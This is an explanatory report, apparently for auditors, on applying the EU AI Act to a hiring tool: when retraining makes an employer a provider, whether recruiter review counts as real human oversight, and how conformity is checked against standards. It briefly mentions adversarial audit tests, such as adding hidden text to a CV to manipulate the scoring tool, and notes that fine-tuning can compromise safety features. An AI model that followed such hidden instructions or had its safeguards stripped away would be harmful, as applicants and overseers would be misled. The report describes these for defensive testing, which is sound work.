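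Computing power is an attractive criterion because it is measurable, and a company can usually calculate its own share from its hardware and training time. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly, and it made the threshold relative because the same training data requires more computation on a larger model. But small modifications can matter too. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) warn that companies that fine-tune or otherwise modify a model can improve its capabilities or compromise its safety features, which can make rules for the original developer ineffective. Endal and colleagues also object that the threshold may miss changes that use little computing power but have large effects.

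An inspector could still find a significant change below the one-third threshold, because the guidelines make it only indicative. But the FAQ says that modifiers become providers "specifically" when they exceed one third, and most companies will probably rely on the FAQ. Endal and colleagues describe an IT firm that built chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4, adding its own prompts and a search of customers' documents, and sold them under a new name. The firm concluded that it was not the provider of a new model. That seems right, since it never retrained GPT-4, but the firm made this judgment itself, with advice from the company of one of the article's authors.

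Even above the threshold, a modifier of a model without systemic risk has limited duties. It must document only its own changes and new training data. If the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier must also meet the duties for such models and notify the Commission.

### The hiring tool

The employer's retraining is probably a substantial modification, unless the vendor planned for it. It happened after the tool went on sale. The tool's purpose hasn't changed, so the retraining counts only if it affects compliance. The high-risk requirements include standards for training data, and the data described in the vendor's file no longer fully explain how the tool scores people. If the employer used to favour graduates of two local universities, the tool may have learned to do the same, and nobody has assessed that risk.

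The employer could reply that this was routine maintenance with the same kind of data. That argument would be more convincing if the vendor had originally trained the tool on this employer's applications and the employer had only added the latest year's. It is weak if the original data came from many employers.

The missing record is the vendor's change plan as it stood at the first conformity assessment. If the plan doesn't cover retraining by customers, the employer has probably become the provider. If the plan allows retraining on a customer's past hires within stated limits, the employer remains a deployer as long as test results show that the new version stayed within those limits. A "retrain on your data" button would suggest that the vendor expected customers to retrain the system, but not that the vendor had assessed the consequences.

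The inspector should also ask who retrained the model. If the employer sent its hiring data to the vendor, and the vendor chose the settings, trained the new model and sent it back as an update, the vendor has a much weaker case that the employer made the modification. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models treat control over the model's weights as an important factor in a similar situation. The support tickets and training log should show which company did the work.

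## Is there real human oversight?

In the hiring case, the employer can point to a recruiter who opened 40 files and changed two outcomes. From December 2027, an inspector will have to decide whether that counts as human oversight under the AI Act. Courts have already begun to answer a similar question under data protection law.

### What the provider and the deployer must do

Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

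- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure.

For remote biometric identification, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. An inspector can check this by counting the names in a log, but Article 14 has no rule for recruitment that can be checked by a similar count.

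Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, the deployer's main duty is to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Digital Omnibus did not change this wording, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Deployers remain free to organise their own resources, and neither article sets a minimum time per file or a share of errors that an overseer must catch.

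The provider has to make it possible for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but the deployer controls much of what causes it. A vendor could put a warning about over-reliance on every screen while the employer expects its recruiters to clear 180 files an hour, or one every 20 seconds. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

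The EU's data protection supervisor requires more for "effective" oversight than a list of abilities. Human involvement must have a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm (EDPS, 2025). A recruiter who could have overridden a bad score but never noticed it would not meet that definition. The definition doesn't specify how much impact is enough, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) explains that a threshold is hard to set because there is no agreed measure of "safe enough" and the result depends on the technology, the person and the setting together.

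### What to inspect and what to test

An inspector can settle some of these points by looking at documents and screens, but others require watching what people do when the system is wrong.

| Question | Evidence | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Does the stop function work? | A trial on a test system | Inspect |
| Did the overseers receive training? | Attendance records, course material | Inspect |
| May they override the tool? | Written procedure, account permissions, past overrides | Inspect |
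| Do they have time? | Workloads, targets, file-opening logs | Inspect |
| Do they notice errors? | Their response to errors the auditor already knows about | Test |
| Do they act on errors they notice? | Whether the final decision changes | Test |

Checklists help with the first four rows. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the list in Article 14 into questions for recruitment systems, such as whether overseers can adjust a ranking outside predefined exceptional cases and how the company trains them to interpret explanations.

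Under the principles in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an overseer has real authority only if overriding the system won't hurt their career when they have a throughput target to meet. A recruiter may have an override button but lose a bonus for falling behind. The account permissions alone would overstate that recruiter's authority, so an inspector should ask for the bonus scheme as well.

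A test also needs a definition of an error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. The main risk it lists is that the system rates applicants as less suitable than they are. These applicants end up low in the ranking, so a recruiter who opens only the highest-scoring files will miss them.

### Experiments on overseers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The team first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play job and loan applicants. The participants added up numbers for five minutes, then played a game in which they chose how much borrowed money to pay back. The team trained AI models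 to predict their results. The "generic" models could use gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" models had no access to either.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with advice from a generic model, advice from a fair model, or no advice. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. The team told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

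Despite the warning, participants were no less likely to follow the generic AI than the fair one. They had favoured women without AI, but discriminated against both women and Italians with the generic AI. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias.

These overseers often went against the AI's advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. An inspector who counted overrides would have thought the oversight very active, yet the AI's discrimination still affected the overseers' choices.

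*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports follow-up interviews in which participants generally prioritized their employer's perspective over challenging its norms. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An inspector should therefore read the employer's instructions to its recruiters as well as the recruiters' training certificates.

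In a second hiring experiment, people followed the machine much more closely. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues gave 528 people in the United States a job description, five CVs and four minutes to pick three candidates for interview. Two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men were equally qualified. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the simulated AI never recommended him.

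Without AI recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. For high-status jobs, they picked a white majority 49% of the time without AI and 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates. When the AI's bias was more moderate, at levels taken from tests of real language models, their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's rate. Severe bias still swayed participants who rated the recommendations as poor.

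Because the four main candidates were equally qualified, no single choice in this experiment was a mistake. The bias appears only across many decisions, so an inspector who checked the files one at a time would have found nothing to object to.

Choosing the unqualified candidate is a rough sign of inattention. Participants chose him in 345 of 2,300 trials (15%), and the researchers excluded those trials from the analysis. The 90% figure therefore covers only trials in which people passed a basic attention check. They had about a minute for each qualified CV, about three times as long as the recruiter in the hiring case spent.

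Professional recruiters might do better than people recruited online. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks from their own work, and the studies that found the bias in similar conditions found weaker evidence of it. This is a good reason not to apply the 90% figure directly to an HR department. But recruiters' performance still matters because employers depend on them. University of Washington (2025) quotes a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

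Wrong AI advice can still mislead physicians who have been trained to evaluate it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice available from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate the output critically. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. This group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Training records alone would therefore not show an inspector whether physicians can reliably catch an AI's errors.

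Long experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

The interface can also affect how well people use AI advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training received advice that was wrong in half the cases. Some also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy record and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. A vendor could run a similar trial on its own interface before selling the product.

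Two pathology studies look more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which AI assistance corrected 477 of 5,264 diagnoses, and only 12 met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that experts abandoned a correct judgment for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the errors larger.

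Those percentages include all the cases in which the AI was right. They are useful for judging whether a hospital should use the tool. To measure how well the hospital's pathologists resist wrong advice, an auditor would have to divide by the number of times the advice was wrong.

### Why override rates prove so little

The recruiter in the hiring case changed two of the 40 outcomes, an override rate of 5%. Three very different recruiters could produce that figure:

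| | Files the tool got wrong | Errors corrected | Correct results changed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5% |
| Recruiter B | 20 | 2 | 0 | 5% |
| Recruiter C | 4 | 0 | 2 | 5% |

Recruiter A caught all of the tool's errors, B missed 18 of 20, and C missed all four and introduced two more. The override rate depends on both the tool's accuracy and the recruiter's judgment, so an inspector who has only the rate can't separate the two.

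A higher override rate isn't necessarily better. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service firms in which higher rates of exceptions by managers were associated with worse hires on average. But *Human, Algorithm, or Both* (2026) describes research finding that better AI can make recruiters less attentive, and that experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had the higher-quality AI. A low override rate may therefore mean both that the tool is accurate and that nobody is checking it.

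An auditor can distinguish real oversight from nominal oversight by planting errors. Suppose a recruiter reviews an AI tool's assessments of job applications, and the auditor adds 20 fictional applications to the normal queue, each with a known mistake in the tool's output. The tool might credit an applicant with a nursing licence that isn't on the CV, or miss ten years of work because it misread a file. If the recruiter catches 18 of the mistakes, the catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 97%. If the recruiter catches three, the rate is 15%, with an interval of roughly 5% to 36%. These intervals don't overlap, so 20 files are enough to tell the two cases apart.

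Planted errors also give the auditor a known right answer, which real hiring decisions lack because nobody knows for certain who would have been good at the job. The errors need to resemble the tool's real ones, since any recruiter would notice an obviously unqualified applicant at the top of the list. Recruiters shouldn't know which files are tests, and the employer has to remove the fictional applicants before it sends invitations.

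This method won't detect the kind of bias in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, where each choice looks reasonable by itself. To detect that bias, the auditor has to compare how often the recruiter selects each group, using many matched CVs that differ only in the signs of race or gender.

The AI Act doesn't require any of these tests or set a pass mark. Two inspectors who ran the same test would get similar catch rates, but they could still disagree about whether 60% is high enough for oversight to count as effective.

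### What courts have counted as human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) quotes the recital that explains this article, which gives e-recruiting "without any human intervention" as an example. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

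*Constitutive vs. Corrective* reads Article 22 as requiring a human in the decision process itself, whereas an Article 14 overseer can monitor a system and step in without taking part in every decision. An employer could therefore comply with one article but not the other.

*OQ v Land Hessen* is usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency for her data, it told her the score but treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in protection, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the lender's decision and the lender couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

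The EU's Court of Justice treated the score itself as the automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. What mattered to the Court was that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court took that description from the referring court.

An inspector can calculate the share of low scorers whom a bank refused. Like an override rate, that share doesn't show whether the loan officers were careful, because an officer who studied every file and agreed with an accurate score would produce the same figures as one who simply followed the score. The officers' care matters less under Article 22, which is about how far the decision depends on the score. But there is no threshold for when a decision "draws strongly" on the score, so two inspectors could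 disagree about a bank that refuses 80% of low scorers.

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, Uber said that members of its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case manually. The court found that Uber had not shown this to be much more than a symbolic act. Uber had no personal contact with the drivers and didn't hear their side. It also gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent.

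Uber lost because it did not produce evidence that it should have been able to produce. The court could have assessed the human review if Uber had provided a file showing who reviewed each case, what they read, whether they contacted the driver and how often they reversed the software's decisions. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, explains that the reviewer must also be able to change the decision.

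In the parallel case against the ride-hailing company Ola, drivers wanted information about a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and the allocation of journeys. The court treated the fraud score as an automated decision. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the ruling, the court applied the same standard, that human monitoring must be meaningful and not a token act. Ola had to give the drivers enough information to understand the reasons for a decision and challenge it.

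Both appeals were about access to information, so neither court order was a fine for using automated decisions. According to ADCU, the drivers' union, Uber later incurred €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with the order in two drivers' cases.

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million for the automated deactivations themselves, which dated from 2018 to 2022, according to *Automated decisions*, published by CNIL, the French authority that cooperated in the investigation. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports Uber's reply that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and never became permanent without human review. Uber also disputed the finding that a computer had permanently removed some drivers with low ratings. A company that relies on human review should therefore check when the review happens, because a driver who is suspended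 first loses income while waiting for it.

### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulations describe the reviewer's work instead of using a word such as "meaningful". They apply when a business uses technology to replace human decision-making or substantially replace it, which means using the output to make a decision without human involvement. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must:

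- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

Colorado's AI law of 2024 took another approach. It covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, and defined such a factor as one that an AI system generates, that assists in making the decision and that is capable of altering the outcome. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law to 30 June 2026 to allow time for further revision, so anyone applying it should check the current text before relying on that phrase. (New York City's hiring law has a third wording, "substantially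 assist or replace".)

A Californian employer can avoid the rules for automated decisions by adding a competent reviewer, so an inspector has to find out whether the reviewer really analyses anything. Under Colorado's 2024 wording, adding a reviewer made no difference, because a score could alter the outcome however carefully someone read the file. An inspector could establish this more easily, but the wording also covered tools with a small role. A score that counted for 5% of an applicant's total could still alter the outcome between two close candidates.

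California's test is more useful for judging oversight. An inspector can check a reviewer's authority by looking at permissions and procedures, and their knowledge by asking them to explain a few scores. Two inspectors could still disagree about what counts as "analyse", but they would be judging the same activity.

### The hiring tool

The 360 applicants whose files nobody opened are a fairly clear case. The score put them below fortieth place, and the employer rejected all of them. A person's choice to read only 40 files was a decision about workload, not about any applicant, though the employer could cite it as human involvement. Two inspectors should agree that these rejections were solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR and involved no human review under California's definition. The employer would need one of the GDPR's exceptions and the safeguards that go with it.

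The result under Article 14 is less certain, because an overseer doesn't have to read every file. The employer might have met the standard by having the recruiter read a random sample of the rejected applications without seeing their scores. If the recruiter read 60 of the 360 and thought three deserved an interview, the employer could estimate that about 18 of the whole group did, though the estimate would be rough because the sample is so small. The employer had no such check, and the two changes could not have helped anyone below fortieth place.

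The 40 opened files are harder to judge. The recruiter had the authority to override the tool and did so twice. Twenty seconds is enough to confirm that an applicant has a driving licence, but probably not to compare a two-page CV with a job description. The inspector should find out what the recruiter was checking for, and then plant errors of that kind. Without such a test, inspectors could disagree about whether the recruiter was careful and the tool accurate, or the recruiter was approving the tool's decisions without checking them.

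Even the 20-second figure depends on the tool having logged when the recruiter opened and closed each file. Without those logs, the inspector has only the recruiter's memory to rely on.

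## Checking a system against requirements and technical standards

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set the requirements for high-risk systems, but they contain few methods of measurement and almost no numbers. An auditor can, for example, plant errors in a recruiter's queue and measure the share the recruiter catches, but has no pass mark to compare the result with.

To check a system against a requirement, an auditor needs a standard or other specification that explains the requirement, a test method, an acceptance level (the result that counts as a pass) and evidence. The stroke-detection software in the FDA example had all four, but the hiring tool does not have all four.

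| What the auditor needs | Stroke software | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Updates must follow the authorised plan | Accuracy must be "appropriate" |
| Standard or specification | The plan's modification protocol | No harmonised standard yet |
| Test method | Run the new version on a fixed set of scans | The vendor chooses |
| Acceptance level | It finds at least 90% of strokes | The vendor chooses |
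| Evidence | Test report | The vendor's test report and documentation |

Two inspectors given the stroke software's test report would agree on whether the software complies, but they could accept every number in the hiring tool vendor's report and still disagree about whether that tool complies.

### Self-assessment and outside assessment

The Act has two basic assessment procedures. Under internal control, set out in Annex VI, the provider checks its own quality management system and compares its technical documentation with the requirements. It also confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. Under Annex VII, a notified body makes the assessment.

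| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Other biometrics | A notified body |
| Products under Section A of Annex I, even if they also have an Annex III use | Whoever the product law requires |

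Common specifications are technical rules that the European Commission can adopt when standards are missing. A CE mark on a hiring tool means only that the vendor has declared the tool compliant.

The second row is empty for now, because no harmonised standard covers Articles 9 to 15. If that is still true in December 2027, and the Commission has adopted no common specifications, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need a notified body.

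Some manufacturers of ordinary products could have the same problem. Where product law lets them assess their own products, Article 43(3), as amended by the European Parliament and Council, allows this only if they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications "covering all requirements" in Articles 8 to 15. A toymaker could follow every toy safety standard and still need an outside assessor because one AI standard was late. The toymaker's duties don't start until August 2028, so the standards bodies have some time.

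The same article deals with a possible shortage of assessors. A notified body that already certifies medical devices, for example, may also assess the AI in them, provided its existing designation included checks on matters such as its independence and expertise. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

### Sorting the 87 requirements

In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) counted the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and sorted them by type. They divided the text into its smallest numbered parts, then split any part that contained more than one "shall" or "must". For example, Article 9(6) contains one duty to test the system and another about what the testing must achieve.

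This produced 111 candidates, and the team removed 24 of them, leaving 87. Four of those removed came from Article 8, which only requires compliance with the articles that follow. Seven were permissions, six concerned the Commission, notified bodies or the Act itself, and seven only introduced a list. Anyone who applies the same rules to the same text should get the same count.

The next step took more judgment. Four raters sorted the 87 requirements into three types:

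- **AI-specific risks**, such as the requirement that training data be relevant and sufficiently representative.
- **Processes**, such as the requirement to establish a risk management system.
- **Documents**, such as the requirement to put the provider's contact details in the instructions for use.

| Article | AI-specific risks | Processes | Documents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9: Risk management | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
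| 10: Data | 11 | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| 11: Technical documentation | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 12: Logging | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| 13: Information for deployers | 2 | 0 | 14 | 16 |
| 14: Human oversight | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| 15: Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| **Total** | **27** | **40** | **20** | **87** |

More than two thirds of the requirements are about processes or documents. Article 9 is the clearest case, because it requires providers to find and address their systems' risks but does not list those risks. An auditor can confirm that a provider has a risk register, reviews it and acts on it, even if the register omits the most serious risk.

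Each rater could add a second label and marked every label as low, medium or high confidence. The team weighted the votes by confidence, so two highly confident raters could outvote two with medium confidence. The raters settled ties by discussion. The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of the kappa statistic for more than two raters.

| Classification | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
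| All three types together | 0.69 |
| Documents | 0.73 |
| Processes | 0.66 |
| AI-specific risks | 0.61 |

By a common convention, "substantial" agreement begins at 0.61. Some pairs of raters scored lower than the group. Scores for pairs ranged from 0.46, on AI-specific risks, to 0.83.

The raters never looked at an AI system, so 0.69 is not the rate at which inspectors would agree about compliance. Raters could all agree that the accuracy requirement concerns an AI-specific risk and still disagree about whether a particular tool meets it.

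The raters were also unusually likely to agree. All four had backgrounds in AI engineering and research and worked at the same institution. They had practised on 21 of the requirements, discussed their differences and revised the codebook until their agreement reached at least 0.61 for every type. They then classified the full set of 87, almost a quarter of which they had already discussed. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that agreement within such a group shows that the classifications are consistent, but not that they are correct. A lawyer and a hospital inspector given only the codebook would probably agree less.

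For AI-specific risks, the raters also wrote down what could go wrong. They produced 107 labels for 44 requirements, 17 of which the final vote put into another type. Two researchers merged the labels into a list of 40 risk sources, such as inaccurate data labels, automation bias and data poisoning. An auditor can compare this list with a provider's risk register, but it is only a minimum. For example, it omits distribution shift, which occurs when a tool is used on applicants unlike those in its training data. A provider would still have to consider that risk under Article 9.

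A requirement's type doesn't always determine how to check it. Seven of the eight logging requirements are classified as process requirements, but an auditor can test logging directly by scoring ten applications and checking the log for ten entries.

### Working one requirement through to a test

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) groups the Act's obligations under 11 headings, splits these into 48 sub-requirements, and links them to 66 specific checks. The checks come from sources such as ISO standards, the GDPR, research papers and a manual from ISACA, an association of IT auditors.

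Each check is either a control, in which the auditor looks at a procedure, document or safeguard, or a test, in which the auditor measures what the system does. The method also specifies whether the auditor should examine the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product.

The accuracy requirement goes through the method as follows:

1. The legal source is Article 15, under the heading "technical robustness and safety".
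2. The sub-requirement is "accuracy and uncertainty".
3. The check is model calibration, which means reviewing whether the system's confidence scores match its performance.
4. The check is a test, and its target is the model.

Suppose the hiring tool gives each applicant a probability of being suitable. The auditor takes 100 applicants whom the tool rated at about 70% and finds out how many were suitable. If 70 were, the tool is well calibrated in that range. If only 40 were, it is overconfident.

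Two auditors could repeat this test and get similar results, but calibration is different from accuracy. If one applicant in ten is suitable, a tool that gives everyone a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking them. The method also sets no numerical limit on how far the confidence scores may differ from the results.

Buscemi and colleagues applied their method to a real system at Scania, the Swedish vehicle manufacturer. The system uses AI to detect cyberattacks on the networks inside vehicles. For accuracy, the completed entry records that the performance metrics include confidence intervals and that engineers can adjust the thresholds that trigger detection rules. The technical documentation entry lists the detection rate, the delay under heavy traffic and calibration curves as items to include. The entries contain no minimum detection rate. They intended the method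 as a common structure, not a set of prescriptions, so someone else has to set that minimum.

Of the 66 checks, 53 are controls and 13 are tests. All seven checks on human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over. An auditor could complete all seven without learning whether the recruiter using the hiring tool notices errors.

### Who decides what accuracy is "appropriate"

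Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to declare a system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but doesn't specify a metric or a minimum score, so for now the provider chooses both.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the minimum. Suppose 40 of the 400 applicants are suitable, and the tool shortlists 40 people, of whom 24 are suitable. It misses 16 suitable applicants and shortlists 16 unsuitable ones, so it is right about 368 of the 400, or 92%. But it finds only 60% of the suitable applicants, and a tool that rejected everybody would be right about 90% of the 400. The vendor could truthfully declare either 92% or 60%, and would presumably prefer 92%.

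Suppose a customer's contract requires the tool to find at least 60% of suitable applicants. If it finds 24 out of 40, it just passes. But the 95% confidence interval for such a small sample runs from about 45% to 74%, so a second auditor who used different applications could easily fail the same tool. The contract would also have to specify the test set and the sample size.

The vendor would also need to define "suitable". It could use recruiters' past choices, but then a tool that copied their prejudices would score well. It could use later job performance instead, but that exists only for people the employer hired.

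A harmonised standard or common specification could supply some of these details. Until one does, a market surveillance authority might be the first outsider to question the 60%, after the tool is already in use, and the vendor could dispute the authority's view in court.

Under Article 8, providers must take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art" when meeting the Act's requirements, which gives inspectors one point of comparison. If five rival tools each find 75% to 80% of suitable applicants on the same test set, a vendor will struggle to defend a tool that finds only 60%. But vendors rarely publish results that an inspector could compare, and the inspector would have to decide which products are similar enough.

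"Generally acknowledged" suggests established practice rather than the best result from a research laboratory. But established practice changes, so an unmodified tool that matched its rivals at its first assessment could be well behind them two years later. Two inspectors could also disagree about which year's rivals to compare it with.

Inspectors already have to apply a similar phrase under the new ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. Under recital 12 of the EU's Omnibus, a provider's safeguards are adequate if they align with "state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. An inspector can test the second condition by trying to generate the images, but has no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". If 3 attempts in 1,000 succeed, two inspectors could disagree about whether the safeguards meet that condition.

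### The European standards so far

The missing methods and numbers could come from the standards that the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write for the Act. They have finished the one on quality management, EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents as the first standard to support the Act. It appears in older documents as prEN 18286, because "pr" marks a draft. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

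Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet on Luxembourg's official quality portal, lists the other main standards as they stood in July. We matched them to the Act's articles by subject.

| Subject | Standard | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Published |
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Datasets and bias (Article 10) | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | Drafts |
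| Logging (Article 12) | prEN 18229-1 | Draft |
| Transparency (Article 13) | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | prEN 18229-3 | Draft |
| Accuracy of computer vision (Article 15) | prEN 18281 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft |

Article 17, which EN 18286 covers, is not among the articles that Schnitzer and colleagues divided into 87 requirements. A provider could therefore follow EN 18286 in full and still have no harmonised standard for data, human oversight or accuracy.

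A published standard gains legal effect only after the European Commission has checked that it accurately reflects the Act and cited it in the Official Journal. A system that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, so an inspector who thinks it breaks the rules has to show why. In its request to the standards bodies, the Commission limits this presumption to the requirements that the standard, or the part the provider followed, covers. An inspector should therefore check a standard's scope before accepting it as evidence of conformity.

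A high-risk system also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements.

The data sheet lists no European draft on the accuracy of tools that score people. It lists an international draft, ISO/IEC 4213, on measuring performance in tasks such as classification and recommendation. A shared method of measurement would make it harder for the hiring vendor to declare the 92% and omit the 60%, but it wouldn't by itself establish whether 60% is enough.

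To save time, the standards bodies are also letting committees skip the formal vote on a draft standard. A draft normally goes to national members for comment, in a stage called the enquiry, before the vote. The risk management draft reached the enquiry stage in May 2026, according to the title page of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). If the enquiry result is positive and the committee skips the vote, it will deal with the comments in the standard's next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Auditors may therefore have to work with an ambiguous term until the second edition, even if a national member has pointed it out. CEN-CENELEC describes the measure as exceptional and temporary. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how the standards are written in *Commission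 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### What an ISO certificate covers

A vendor may also show an inspector a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. The certificate covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk procedures, internal audits and arrangements for improvement, but not its products. A company that follows excellent procedures can still sell a tool that misses 40% of suitable applicants and keep a valid certificate.

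The certificate doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act either, because the Commission has not cited the standard. It can still save a provider some work. The UK standards body, in BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026*, says that companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 system can use a mapping between that system and the Act's obligations. (BSI sells the standard.)

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, including requirements on auditors' competence and the time they need for an audit. This should make certificates from different certifiers more comparable, but certifiers still audit the organisation rather than a particular AI system. An inspector should read the scope on the certificate, since it may cover only one office or business unit and not the team that built the hiring tool.

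### What complete paperwork proves

Suppose the hiring vendor gives an inspector a complete file: a quality manual that follows EN 18286, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a risk register, a description of the training data, and instructions with a declared accuracy of 92%. The inspector can conclude that the documents exist and cover the required subjects. This settles most of the 20 document requirements, and a missing document would itself be a breach.

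A small vendor's file may legitimately be shorter. Under the Omnibus, small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and the quality management system only has to be proportionate to the provider's size. Inspectors should not treat the number of pages as evidence for or against compliance.

To check the process requirements, the inspector needs both the written procedure and records of what people did. A good method is to pick one past update and follow it from the request through the tests to the approval. If the approval is dated before the tests, the vendor didn't follow its own process.

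The requirements on AI-specific risks mostly need testing.

| Statement in the vendor's file | What the documents can prove | What the inspector should test |
|---|---|---|
| "The training data represent the applicants" | Where the data came from | Compare the data with the people who applied |
| "The tool is 92% accurate" | That the vendor ran a test | Score new applications with known outcomes, using more than one metric |
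| "Reviewers can reverse any score" | That the function exists on paper | Reverse a score and see whether the shortlist changes |
| "The tool resists manipulation" | That the vendor considered attacks | Add hidden text to a CV and score it again |

The inspector can run the last two tests in an afternoon. The first two take longer and depend on the employer's data on who applied and how the people it hired performed.

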